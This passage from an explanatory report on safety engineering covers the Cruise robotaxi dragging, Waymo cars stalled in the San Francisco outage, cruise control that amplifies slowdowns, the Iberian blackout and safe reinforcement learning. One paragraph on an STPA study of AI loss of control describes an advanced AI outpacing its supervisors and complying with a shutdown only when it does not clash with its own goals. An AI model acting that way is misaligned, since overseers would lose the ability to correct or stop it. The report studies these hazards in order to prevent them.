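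Cruise's managers spent the first night trying to correct news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident, when the Nissan had hit the woman first. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew that the robotaxi had dragged her, but Cruise's representatives did not mention this in their first meetings with regulators. They played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but the internet connection sometimes failed. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, and it says it has updated the software.

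Both investigations have limits. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. He also objects to summing up the crash as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because that leaves out the driver who hit her and fled.

### What the rule caused and what perception caused

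Exponent concludes that the root cause of the dragging was the software mistaking the crash for a side collision, and that the map error was a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, because the software would have ordered an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal collision, and would have treated the car as already in an acceptable place if the map had been correct.

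But these errors made the car move only because of Cruise's fallback rule. The software treated every small object as a possible person, so it had to assume the car might have struck one. It still let the car drive on because the impact seemed to be on the side. This is a weak reason, since a person hit by the side of a car can also end up under a rear wheel.

A more cautious rule would have worked despite the same errors. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath. He recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote operators in Arizona connected to the robotaxi within about five seconds. According to notes from the company's interviews, one operator saw the woman flung onto the bonnet, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not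 interview either operator to check this. If the notes are accurate, a wait of ten or twenty seconds would probably have given someone a chance to stop the car from moving.

The fallback rule did not contribute to the robotaxi's first impact with the woman, and the experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided it. Exponent thinks the impact may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had enough time to stop. Exponent calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would just have avoided contact. But she landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to recognise anything before braking.

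Koopman's case is stronger if we go back two seconds. The robotaxi's cameras recorded the Nissan hitting the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, when the robotaxi was still more than 20 metres from the point where it would hit her. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it considered only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's own path. A car that slowed down whenever it saw someone get hit in the next lane would have had plenty of room.

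Koopman suspects that designers let a car move so soon after a collision in response to intense criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic.

### Robotaxis in the way

San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) note that nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but they still count the incidents as safety problems because the cars delayed responders and distracted them from the emergency. A robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance satisfies passive safety, and even passive friendly safety if the ambulance had room to brake, but the patient still has to wait longer for help.

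Koopman and Widen also describe cases where many robotaxis were stranded at once. In one, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and robotaxis on a different street stopped. They ask what would happen if a disaster cut off communications or the power to traffic lights.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left about 30 per cent of San Francisco without power. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars, so both figures probably count some cars more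 than once.

People had to go and retrieve cars at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the outage.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During the outage they asked so often that a backlog of requests built up. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. That may explain the gridlock in general, but it doesn't explain why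 fire crews were blocked.

Cars that stop and wait for remote help can block the road when many of them need it at once. Suppose one remote worker looks after 20 cars and each request takes a minute to answer. If every car asks once an hour, the worker is busy for a third of the time and most cars get a quick reply. If the traffic lights fail and every car needs help again after five minutes of driving, the worker can still answer only one request a minute, so each car gets its turn every 20 minutes. It drives for five minutes and stands still for 15, which means three-quarters of the fleet is blocking the road at any moment, even though each car is following a cautious rule.

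These figures are invented, and Waymo has not released the real ones. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators the company has for each car, or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. In January, Waymo had told a state regulator that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

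Smaller incidents followed in 2026. In March, a Waymo car on its way to a passenger stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got the car moved within minutes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Independence Day holiday.

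NHTSA, the US agency for road vehicle safety, wrote to developers on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

### Whether stopping is still the better choice

Despite these cases, a car with a serious fault should usually stop. At 25 mph it covers about 11 metres a second, so if its sensors fail for two seconds, it travels about 22 metres without sensor data. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and other drivers can usually see it and go round it. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers block ambulances too.

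This argument is strongest for a single car with a rare fault and weaker when one event stops many cars at once, because the same event may also put more ambulances on the road. If an earthquake strands ten times as many robotaxis as usual and there are five times as many ambulances on the road, we should expect stopped cars to block ambulances roughly fifty times as often. A designer who uses data from ordinary days to estimate the risk of stopping will badly underestimate that risk in a disaster.

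After a collision, the designer can also have the car wait while a remote worker checks the cameras, instead of moving at once or blocking the road indefinitely. If the check takes half a minute, other road users are delayed by half a minute, which is justified to avoid dragging someone. But Koopman's remedy depends on a worker being free to look, and during the San Francisco outage the remote workers were overwhelmed. A company that relies on remote checks needs enough staff for its worst day, or at least a way to put collisions and blocked emergency vehicles at the front of the queue. After the outage, Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a system for prioritising problems.

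Robotaxi companies also defend their cars with crash statistics. They argue that if a fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, it is safer overall, even if its cars occasionally stop in a bad place. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen report that both Waymo and Cruise made it their main criterion when presenting their safety to the public.

Such comparisons require many miles of driving. Cruise's crash was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. If pedestrian injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. A larger fleet can narrow this range, but its injury rate must still be compared with that of human drivers, and Koopman and Widen consider a fair baseline hard to establish. For example, robotaxis that work mainly in one city are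 hard to compare with drivers nationwide, who use different roads in different weather.

Even a perfect comparison of crashes would leave out the ambulance in San Francisco, because there was no crash. If a patient got worse during those 40 minutes, the fleet's crash record would not show it. Companies could also collect figures on such delays, and a fleet might still do better in a comparison that included them.

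Average risk can also fall while one group's risk rises. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. In a city where 100 people a year die on the roads, 20 of them pedestrians, these cars would cut total deaths to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. The risk balance is clearly positive, yet pedestrians would have good reason to call these cars more dangerous.

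### Koopman and Widen's definition of safety

Koopman is an engineer and Widen a legal scholar, and they trace part of the problem to the standards that car makers use. ISO 26262, which covers faults in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour and harm means physical injury to people. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, but still concentrates on crashes. UL 4600, written specifically for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment, but lets the authors of a safety case decide what "safe" means. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.)

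Koopman and Widen propose that a system is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders' requirements place on the system's risk or on other aspects of the system. Low overall risk would usually be one of the constraints, but it could no longer make up for breaking the others. A car that rolls through stop signs would fail even if a study showed that this prevented some rear-end collisions.

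They also widen the definition of a loss to cover any adverse outcome, regardless of blame, including damage to the system itself and harmful side effects on society. This differs sharply from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model built around a car that never causes an accident. Under the new definition, a robotaxi blocking an ambulance would count as a loss even if the robotaxi was not at fault.

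Designers can't foresee every way a stopped car might affect a city, so Koopman and Widen prefer simple constraints on behaviour to analysing every hazard across the traffic system. For example, a car might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine approaches with its lights and siren on, even if the car's software detects no risk of a collision. It might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

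But constraints can conflict. If a fire engine had approached just after the Cruise robotaxi hit the woman, the first of these rules would have required the car to move, while Koopman's rule about people underneath the car would have required it to stay. The second should obviously take priority, but the definition does not include an order of priority. Someone still has to rank the constraints, as control engineers do when they decide which limits a controller may never relax.

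The proposal may also be broader than necessary, because its constraints can cover equity, for instance when incidents cluster in a poor district. Eleven of the fire department's 74 reports came from the area around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged part of San Francisco. Fearnley and her colleagues would probably call this clustering an ethical matter, separate from safety. The blocked ambulance is a safety problem even if equity is left out, because a patient who suffers from the delay has been harmed under the ordinary definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which does not limit harm to crashes or malfunctions.

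Koopman and Widen answer that companies have a strong incentive to read a standard in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. Some companies will read a definition as covering only crashes if its wording allows that, so it is better to state what else the definition covers.

### What US rules require

J3016 is a recommended practice for terminology, so it does not require cars to stop in a safe place. Federal safety standards for cars mainly test conventional features, and in July 2026 NHTSA still described its work on standards for automated vehicles as an announced effort.

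The agency can also act against a safety defect, which it usually identifies from a pattern of losses. This includes defects in fallback manoeuvres, but the agency often acts only after a manoeuvre has hurt or endangered someone, as in Cruise's recall.

In the July letter, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Car makers that follow ISO 21448 already have to look for functional insufficiencies. Morrison asked developers to fix the problem and promised meetings with them by the end of the month, but his letter is not a technical requirement.

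California has gone further on emergencies with a state law, AB 1777, that sets out how driverless cars and first responders should deal with each other. This includes emergency geofences, areas on a map that the cars should keep out of. San Francisco officials expect Waymo to comply, and complained that the company once took almost an hour to respond to them.

Rules for the remote staff are less settled. In March 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked NHTSA to investigate companies' use of remote staff, after finding that their policies and required qualifications vary widely (Markey, 2026). When a car waits for a remote worker before moving, that worker's training and workload limit how safe the car can be.

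## Controllers that are stable alone and harmful together

During San Francisco's power cut, each stranded robotaxi followed a cautious rule, and so many cars did this at once that they filled the streets. Adaptive cruise control can cause a simpler problem of this kind. Even if every car in a line settles smoothly to its target speed and gap, a slight slowdown at the front can become hard braking at the back.

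### How a slowdown grows along a line of cars

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A car is plant stable if it settles to its equilibrium speed and gap when nothing outside disturbs it, which control theorists call asymptotic stability. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance to the first car has shrunk by the time it reaches the last.

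Engineers define a car's gain as the size of its speed variation divided by that of the car in front. Suppose the gain is 1.1 and the leading car briefly slows by 2 metres per second (m/s). The first follower slows by 2.2 m/s, the second by 2.42, and the tenth by 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2. With a gain of 0.9, the tenth would slow by only 0.7 m/s. Either way, every car returns to its old speed and gap afterwards, so an engineer who tested one car behind a steadily moving one would find nothing wrong.

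A slowdown grows as it passes down the line because each car has to restore its gap. When the car in front slows, the follower responds a little late and the gap shrinks. To widen it again, the follower has to drive more slowly for a while than the car in front did, so the next car has to respond to a larger drop in speed. Measuring the target gap in seconds reduces this effect, because the target distance shrinks as the car slows and there is less distance to recover.

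Without sensor delays, Gunter and colleagues' model of a car's controller is

v' = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(w − v),

where s is the gap, v the car's own speed and w the speed of the car in front. The first term steers the gap towards a target of η metres plus T seconds of travel, and the second matches the two speeds. The car is plant stable for any positive k₁, k₂ and T. If w rises and falls as a sine wave of frequency ω, the equation gives

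gain² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²).

The line is string stable if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency, which is true exactly when

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

A designer can therefore choose values that make each car settle but leave the line unstable. If the measurements of the gap and the car ahead arrive τ seconds late, we have to subtract 2τ(k₁T + k₂) from the left side, so delay makes the condition harder to meet.

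As the dips grow, followers must also brake harder. Suppose the leading driver brakes at 1 m/s², the gain is again 1.1, and no car can brake harder than 3 m/s². The twelfth follower is the first that would need more than this, about 3.1 m/s², so it gets closer to the car in front than its controller is designed to allow. The barrier functions described earlier can keep a pair of cars apart only if the rear car can brake hard enough.

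### Road tests of commercial cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 cars from two manufacturers, including saloons, a hybrid hatchback and sport utility vehicles. All were widely available in the United States. In each test, a leading car drove a planned series of speeds and the test car followed with its cruise control on, while satellite receivers recorded both cars' positions and speeds. They collected more than 1,200 miles of driving data and fitted the model, with a sensor delay, to each car at its shortest and longest following settings.

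All seven cars were string unstable at both settings, and none was close to the limit. Even without the delay, the fitted values give a left side between about 0.3 and 0.9, but string stability requires 2.

The researchers then put seven cars of one model in a line behind an automated leading car, with their cruise control at the closest following setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked more than the car in front, and the last slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven followers, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. In a simulation with the fitted model, the last car slowed only to about 34 mph, so the fitted models may understate the problem.

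The instability varied a lot between car models. In simulations of the same slowdown, one sport utility vehicle at its closest setting lost its cruise control in any line of more than four cars, while the hybrid kept it in lines of up to 15. An unstable system also doesn't amplify every disturbance. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found a 2015 luxury electric car string unstable at both settings, but moderately long lines of these cars would still have damped some disturbances.

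These results are for cars of model years 2015 and 2018, and newer cars may behave differently. The test of a full line also covered just one model. The results are still good evidence that manufacturers can sell a controller that works well for its owner but makes traffic worse for the people behind.

Controllers can make traffic worse without injuring anyone. No one crashed in the eight-car test, and the researchers were most concerned about phantom traffic jams, which form without any visible cause. In some simulations the gap between two cars did fall to zero, but Gunter and colleagues warn that this does not mean real cars would collide, because the model leaves out emergency braking systems. A driver who suddenly has to take over during sharp braking is plausibly at greater risk of a rear-end collision, but we can't estimate that risk from the experiment because its drivers received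 radio warnings.

Human drivers also cause phantom jams, and Gunter and colleagues say that commercial cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than people do. They did not test this. If it is true, replacing human drivers with string-unstable controllers would make traffic smoother.

### Equipment that disconnects to protect itself

A controller can also harm others by protecting itself. Power stations and transformers have protective relays, devices that measure voltage or current and disconnect the equipment when the reading passes a set limit. This prevents damage, but the rest of the network then has to make up for the lost equipment. For example, when a relay disconnects an overloaded power line, the current moves to other lines and may overload them too.

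In the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the equipment that disconnected had been holding the voltage down. An alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which does no useful work itself but affects the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Power lines do both, and a lightly loaded line produces more than it absorbs. Many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power that day, so when one disconnected, the voltage rose for its neighbours.

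Suppose four plants each hold the local voltage down by 3 kilovolts (kV), and their relays disconnect them at 430, 432, 434 and 436 kV. At 428 kV, all four stay connected. If a disturbance adds 2 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 433 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 436 kV and disconnects the other two. By disconnecting to avoid voltages above their own limits, the plants have together raised the voltage to 442 kV, 6 kV above the highest of those limits. If the first relay had been set at 435 kV, the voltage would have stopped at 430 kV with every plant still connected.

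### The Iberian blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind caused by excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

The trouble began with an earlier attempt to stabilise the grid. In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage oscillated twice. Operators damped these oscillations with measures that included reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. These measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, although it was still within the permitted range.

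From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that the drop in output reduced the reactive power they absorbed by about 100 megavars. Smaller wind and solar units also cut their output or disconnected, for reasons the panel could not always establish.

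The first large disconnection came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped on its overvoltage protection. It cut off 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 megavars, more than the whole earlier reduction had removed. At 12:33:16 the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and about a second later another 928 MW in five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further.

Spain and Portugal then fell out of step with the rest of the European grid. Automatic schemes cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand, as designed, but this also disconnected equipment that absorbed reactive power, and the voltage rose again. The whole system collapsed less than 90 seconds after the rapid rise began. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost power, and the outage disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications.

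### Whether the protection worked correctly

A relay can follow its setting exactly and still disconnect a plant too early if the setting is too low. The panel found that many settings violated the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid. Some limits were below the voltage at which the rules required a plant to stay connected, and some relays acted at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements.

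The Granada transformer shows how a relay can react to a voltage that the grid's operators do not see. The voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below even the stricter 420 kV limit that other European countries use. The relay presumably measured a higher voltage on the side facing the plants. Albustami and Taha note that overvoltage inside plants and their local networks caused several disconnections, and that grid operators generally monitor voltage elsewhere.

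Plants that met every requirement did not necessarily help. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A plant could therefore obey the rules and still disconnect at almost the same voltage they allowed on the grid.

For many of the disconnections, nobody knows whether the relays acted correctly. The panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the 928 MW group, and pv magazine reports that several owners said they had no fault records. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish transmission grid, recommended a review of the settings to prevent "future incorrect disconnections". It has an interest in calling the disconnections incorrect, since early disconnections would be the plant owners' fault. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against both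 Red Eléctrica and power companies, according to Bialek.

The voltage was already rising before the disconnections, which turned the rise into a collapse because little else was holding the voltage down. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and operators had to switch on reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) by hand, which took too long. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The same badly set relays might then have caused only a few local disconnections.

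Self-protection also benefits everyone else. Excessive voltage can destroy a transformer, but a plant that disconnects before it is damaged can start again. The Spanish transmission grid was fully working by about four o'clock the next morning, which would have been unlikely if many plants had stayed connected until their equipment burned out. A relay should delay disconnection for as long as the equipment can safely withstand the voltage, and there should be enough other voltage control that the relay rarely has to act.

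### Leveson's account of accidents

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory of accidents that fits both of these cases. The theory, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations in it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory and builds on it.

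In STAMP, a system is safe while it stays within its safety constraints, and controllers keep it there by acting on it and observing the result. A controller may be a computer, a driver, a company or a regulator. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate. Control can fail because a part breaks, but it can also fail when every part works as designed, because nobody has constrained how the parts affect each other.

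More reliable components don't always make a system safer. An overvoltage relay with too low a threshold can disconnect the plant too early, and a more reliable relay will do so more consistently. A cruise control with perfect sensors and brakes can still have a gain above 1, which means it amplifies speed changes from the car ahead.

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that can lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets. Next, the analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and finally works out why they might occur.

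For a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, the main loss is injury in a rear-end collision. The hazard is a gap too short for a car to stop in. In the control structure, each car's computer measures the gap and operates the engine and brakes, while the driver chooses the following setting and can take over. The manufacturer designs the controller, and a regulator may set rules for it. This structure has a problem because no one in it observes how a disturbance grows along the line, and the leading car gets no feedback from the cars behind.

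In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. The examples and causes below are illustrations, but the delay and minimum speed match those of cars that Gunter and colleagues tested.

| Unsafe control action | Example in a line of cars | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| **The controller does not act when it should** | It does not brake when the car in front slows. | The radar loses sight of that car on a bend. |
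| **It acts when it should not** | It brakes more than the car in front did, although the gap is long enough. | The manufacturer tuned it for comfort behind a single car. |
| **It acts at the wrong time** | It begins to brake nearly a second late. | The sensors and the filtering of their data take time. |
| **It acts for the wrong length of time** | It hands over to the driver while traffic is still slowing. | The system works only above 25 mph. |

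The analyst can turn each row into a constraint, for example that a car must never pass on a larger speed variation than it receives. Someone still has to calculate or measure the gain, because STPA does not supply it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard. They also cite Leveson's claim that STPA has found hazards in non-AI systems that other common methods missed. Leveson developed STPA, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

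### Applying the method to AI systems

Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to loss of control, in which people can no longer control increasingly advanced AI systems. They argue that conventional hazard analysis suits machines whose parts break in predictable ways and whose objectives are fixed, whereas an AI system may learn and adapt, and may create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it to.

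One analysis considers a simple arrangement in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system. It describes how an advanced AI could make each part of the arrangement inadequate: the supervisors, their understanding of the process, the process itself, and the channels for commands and feedback. For example, the supervisors may be too slow because the AI processes information much faster than they do. Or they may believe that the system shares their goals when it actually complies with a command, such as a shutdown, only if the command does not interfere with its own goals.

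The resulting table links such characteristics of AI to the unsafe control actions they could cause. Someone responsible for an AI system can use the table's entries as prompts in the last step of STPA. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate this with an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

The paper does not test the table empirically. Its worked example shows that a person can use the table, but not that the table helps them find more hazards. The paper does not compare the table with other methods and explicitly does not claim that it is the best. It also leaves open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's, for which there can be no evidence yet. It does cite a separate study, Mylius (2025), in which applying STPA to an AI system identified causes that less structured methods may miss.

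A fair test would give two groups of engineers the same AI system, let only one group use the table, and compare the hazards each group found with the problems that later appeared in operation. The current table would be of limited use for the kind of harm in this section because it leaves out interactions between AI agents. Agents that each follow their instructions could still overload a shared service or amplify each other's errors, much as cars amplify a slowdown.

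### Is this the designers' failure?

One could object that these are failures of the people who designed the system, and that it is unfair to call an individual car or power plant unsafe. A cruise control does what its manufacturer built it to do. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) takes a similar view of the grid, pointing out that Spain's renewable plants were able to control the voltage but the rules did not require them to. The Spanish operator had noticed this and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

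The objection is right about responsibility, since a relay cannot be at fault in the way a company can. But the individual controller may still need to change. Some remedies change a single controller, while others require someone to coordinate several controllers or change the rules.

A manufacturer can make one model of car string stable without anyone's cooperation, most directly by lengthening its time gap. The car in the eight-car test had a fitted gap of 0.82 seconds and a delay of 0.95 seconds. With its other settings unchanged, it would need a gap of about 3.5 seconds, which at 50 mph means following at about 86 metres instead of 26. Changing only k₁ and k₂ would not work, because no positive values satisfy the condition when the delay is longer than the time gap. To keep the gap short, the manufacturer would also have to reduce the delay.

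Even one such car helps the people behind it. A car with a gain of 0.5 cancels the growth caused by about seven cars with a gain of 1.1. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single automated car removed the stop-and-go waves from traffic on a ring-shaped track. But most of the benefit goes to strangers, while the owner of such a car gets a longer gap that other drivers may cut into. A manufacturer that competes for customers therefore has little reason to offer such a car unless a regulator limits the gain of every car.

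Better controllers alone cannot keep cars string stable at very short gaps, but cars can follow this closely if they also exchange data by radio, so that each receives information about traffic further ahead. Gunter and colleagues report successful experiments with this, but the cars on sale when they wrote did not have it. It works only if manufacturers agree on what data the cars send, and older cars without transmitters cannot send warnings.

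On the grid, a plant owner can correct a relay set below the required limit, add a short delay, and have the plant respond to voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor, if the rules allow it. The panel recommends all of these changes. Other changes are beyond any plant's control. The panel also wants Spain to keep its grid below 420 kV, as other countries do, and grid operators to switch reactors automatically. Rooftop solar panels need new technical standards, since their owners can't reasonably be expected to study the transmission grid. Emergency schemes need to respond to fast voltage changes as well as power shortages.

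The two cases also differ in what an engineer can learn by testing one controller. An engineer can measure a cruise control's gain with two cars on an empty road, and a gain above 1 is a defect in that model regardless of who else is driving. But no test of a single relay can show whether 430 kV is a safe setting, because that depends on how high the grid's voltage is allowed to go and when the neighbouring plants disconnect. Someone who can see the whole grid has to choose the setting and check that the owners use it.

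## How a learning agent can be made to count harm to others

An engineer can read the rule inside a relay or a cruise control system and change it if it hurts people. A learning agent works out its own rule, so the designer has to shape that rule indirectly, through the goals and limits it learns under.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much numerical reward as possible over time. Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the rewards.

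Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. It earns a reward of 10 for taking a shortcut through a narrow passage, but it knocks down a person standing there, a harm of 5 on the same scale. It earns 8 for taking a detour. If the robot learns from the reward alone, it takes the shortcut, because the reward does not include the harm to the person.

### Always being able to return

Some definitions of safe learning keep the agent from getting stuck or breaking while it explores. Many exploration algorithms are proven to learn efficiently on the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that physical systems rarely allow this; for example, a crashed robot helicopter cannot take off again.

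They therefore require that the agent can always go home. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. The agent's exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

E[P(the agent gets from S_T back to its home state)] ≥ δ.

The average E covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its surroundings work. The agent must use the same return policy for all the surroundings it considers possible. For example, a robot might know that a pit has two exits, one open and one a trap, but not which is which. There is certainly a way out, but any plan has only a 50% chance of working, so entering the pit is unsafe at any level above 0.5.

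Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking for such policies is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which sometimes makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover. The terrain came from a real area of 2 by 1 kilometres, divided into squares 20 metres wide. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. They measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell in 15,000 steps.

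| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| **None** | 3,214 |
| **0.98** | 7,680 |
| **0.90** | 12,660 |
| **0.70** | 35,975 |

Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as it did under even the strictest level in the table. The loosest level gave the best result. The rover's owner may well accept a 30 per cent chance of losing it in exchange for a much better map, but nobody should accept a 30 per cent chance of injuring a bystander.

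A later algorithm, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), gives a similar guarantee with less computation. It starts from points the designer knows are safe and cautiously adds others.

The delivery robot can get back to its charger after either route, so a return-based test allows the shortcut. The designer could change this by defining the home state as "at the charger, with the person unhurt". The test would then forbid permanent injuries but still allow ones that heal. Moldovan and Abbeel's method can also limit the probability of leaving a chosen set of safe states, and the designer could exclude from that set every state in which someone is hurt. Either way, the designer has to add the person to the description, because the requirement to return does not include them.

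### Learning without losing stability

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety through a region of attraction, a set of states from which the agent's policy brings it back to a goal state without leaving the set. For a self-driving car, the goal state might be travelling at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane.

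The agent does not know this region in advance, because it has only a rough model of how it moves. It starts with a policy that works in a small region and a Lyapunov function v, which must fall at every step for the agent to reach its goal. It uses its measurements to build a statistical model that predicts a range for the next value of v. Suppose v is now 1, and the model predicts a next value between 0.7 and 1.1. The agent cannot certify this state, because v might rise. If more measurements narrow the range to between 0.8 and 0.9, v will almost certainly fall, so the agent can certify the state.

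The agent makes this check on a fine grid of states, with a margin for the gaps between them, and certifies the largest region v ≤ c in which every grid point passes. It then looks for an action whose outcome is very uncertain but should still be inside the region. Trying this action narrows the predicted ranges, so the agent can improve its policy and usually certify a larger region. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the certified region lies inside the true one with high probability if the statistical model is well calibrated.

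They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The motor was too weak to recover from large tilts, and the agent's initial model gave the pendulum too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, a small neural network could balance the pendulum from a much larger range of states than the initial policy, and the pendulum had never fallen.

The experiment used narrower ranges than the theory requires, so its guarantee is weaker than the theorem's. The grid also limits the method to simple machines. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables, angle and speed, needs 10,000 points, but a robot with six variables needs a trillion. In 2022, El Mabsout still described research on adding safety to reinforcement learning as in its infancy.

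Berkenkamp and colleagues mention harm to an agent's surroundings as one reason for safe learning, but their guarantee would still hold if a person were in the pendulum's path. Similarly, the delivery robot stays upright and on course during the shortcut, so it never leaves its region of attraction.

### Rules against disturbing things

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, took harm to people as their starting point much earlier. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, someone tells a program to free up disk space, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

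They propose two kinds of rule for agents that plan a sequence of actions in advance. A "don't disturb" rule for a condition C requires that

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in W_j for every j,

where W₀ is the world before the plan begins and W_j is the world after its j-th action. This applies separately to every file, person or other thing that C mentions. A "restore" rule requires only that C hold again after the last action, unless the goal itself rules C out.

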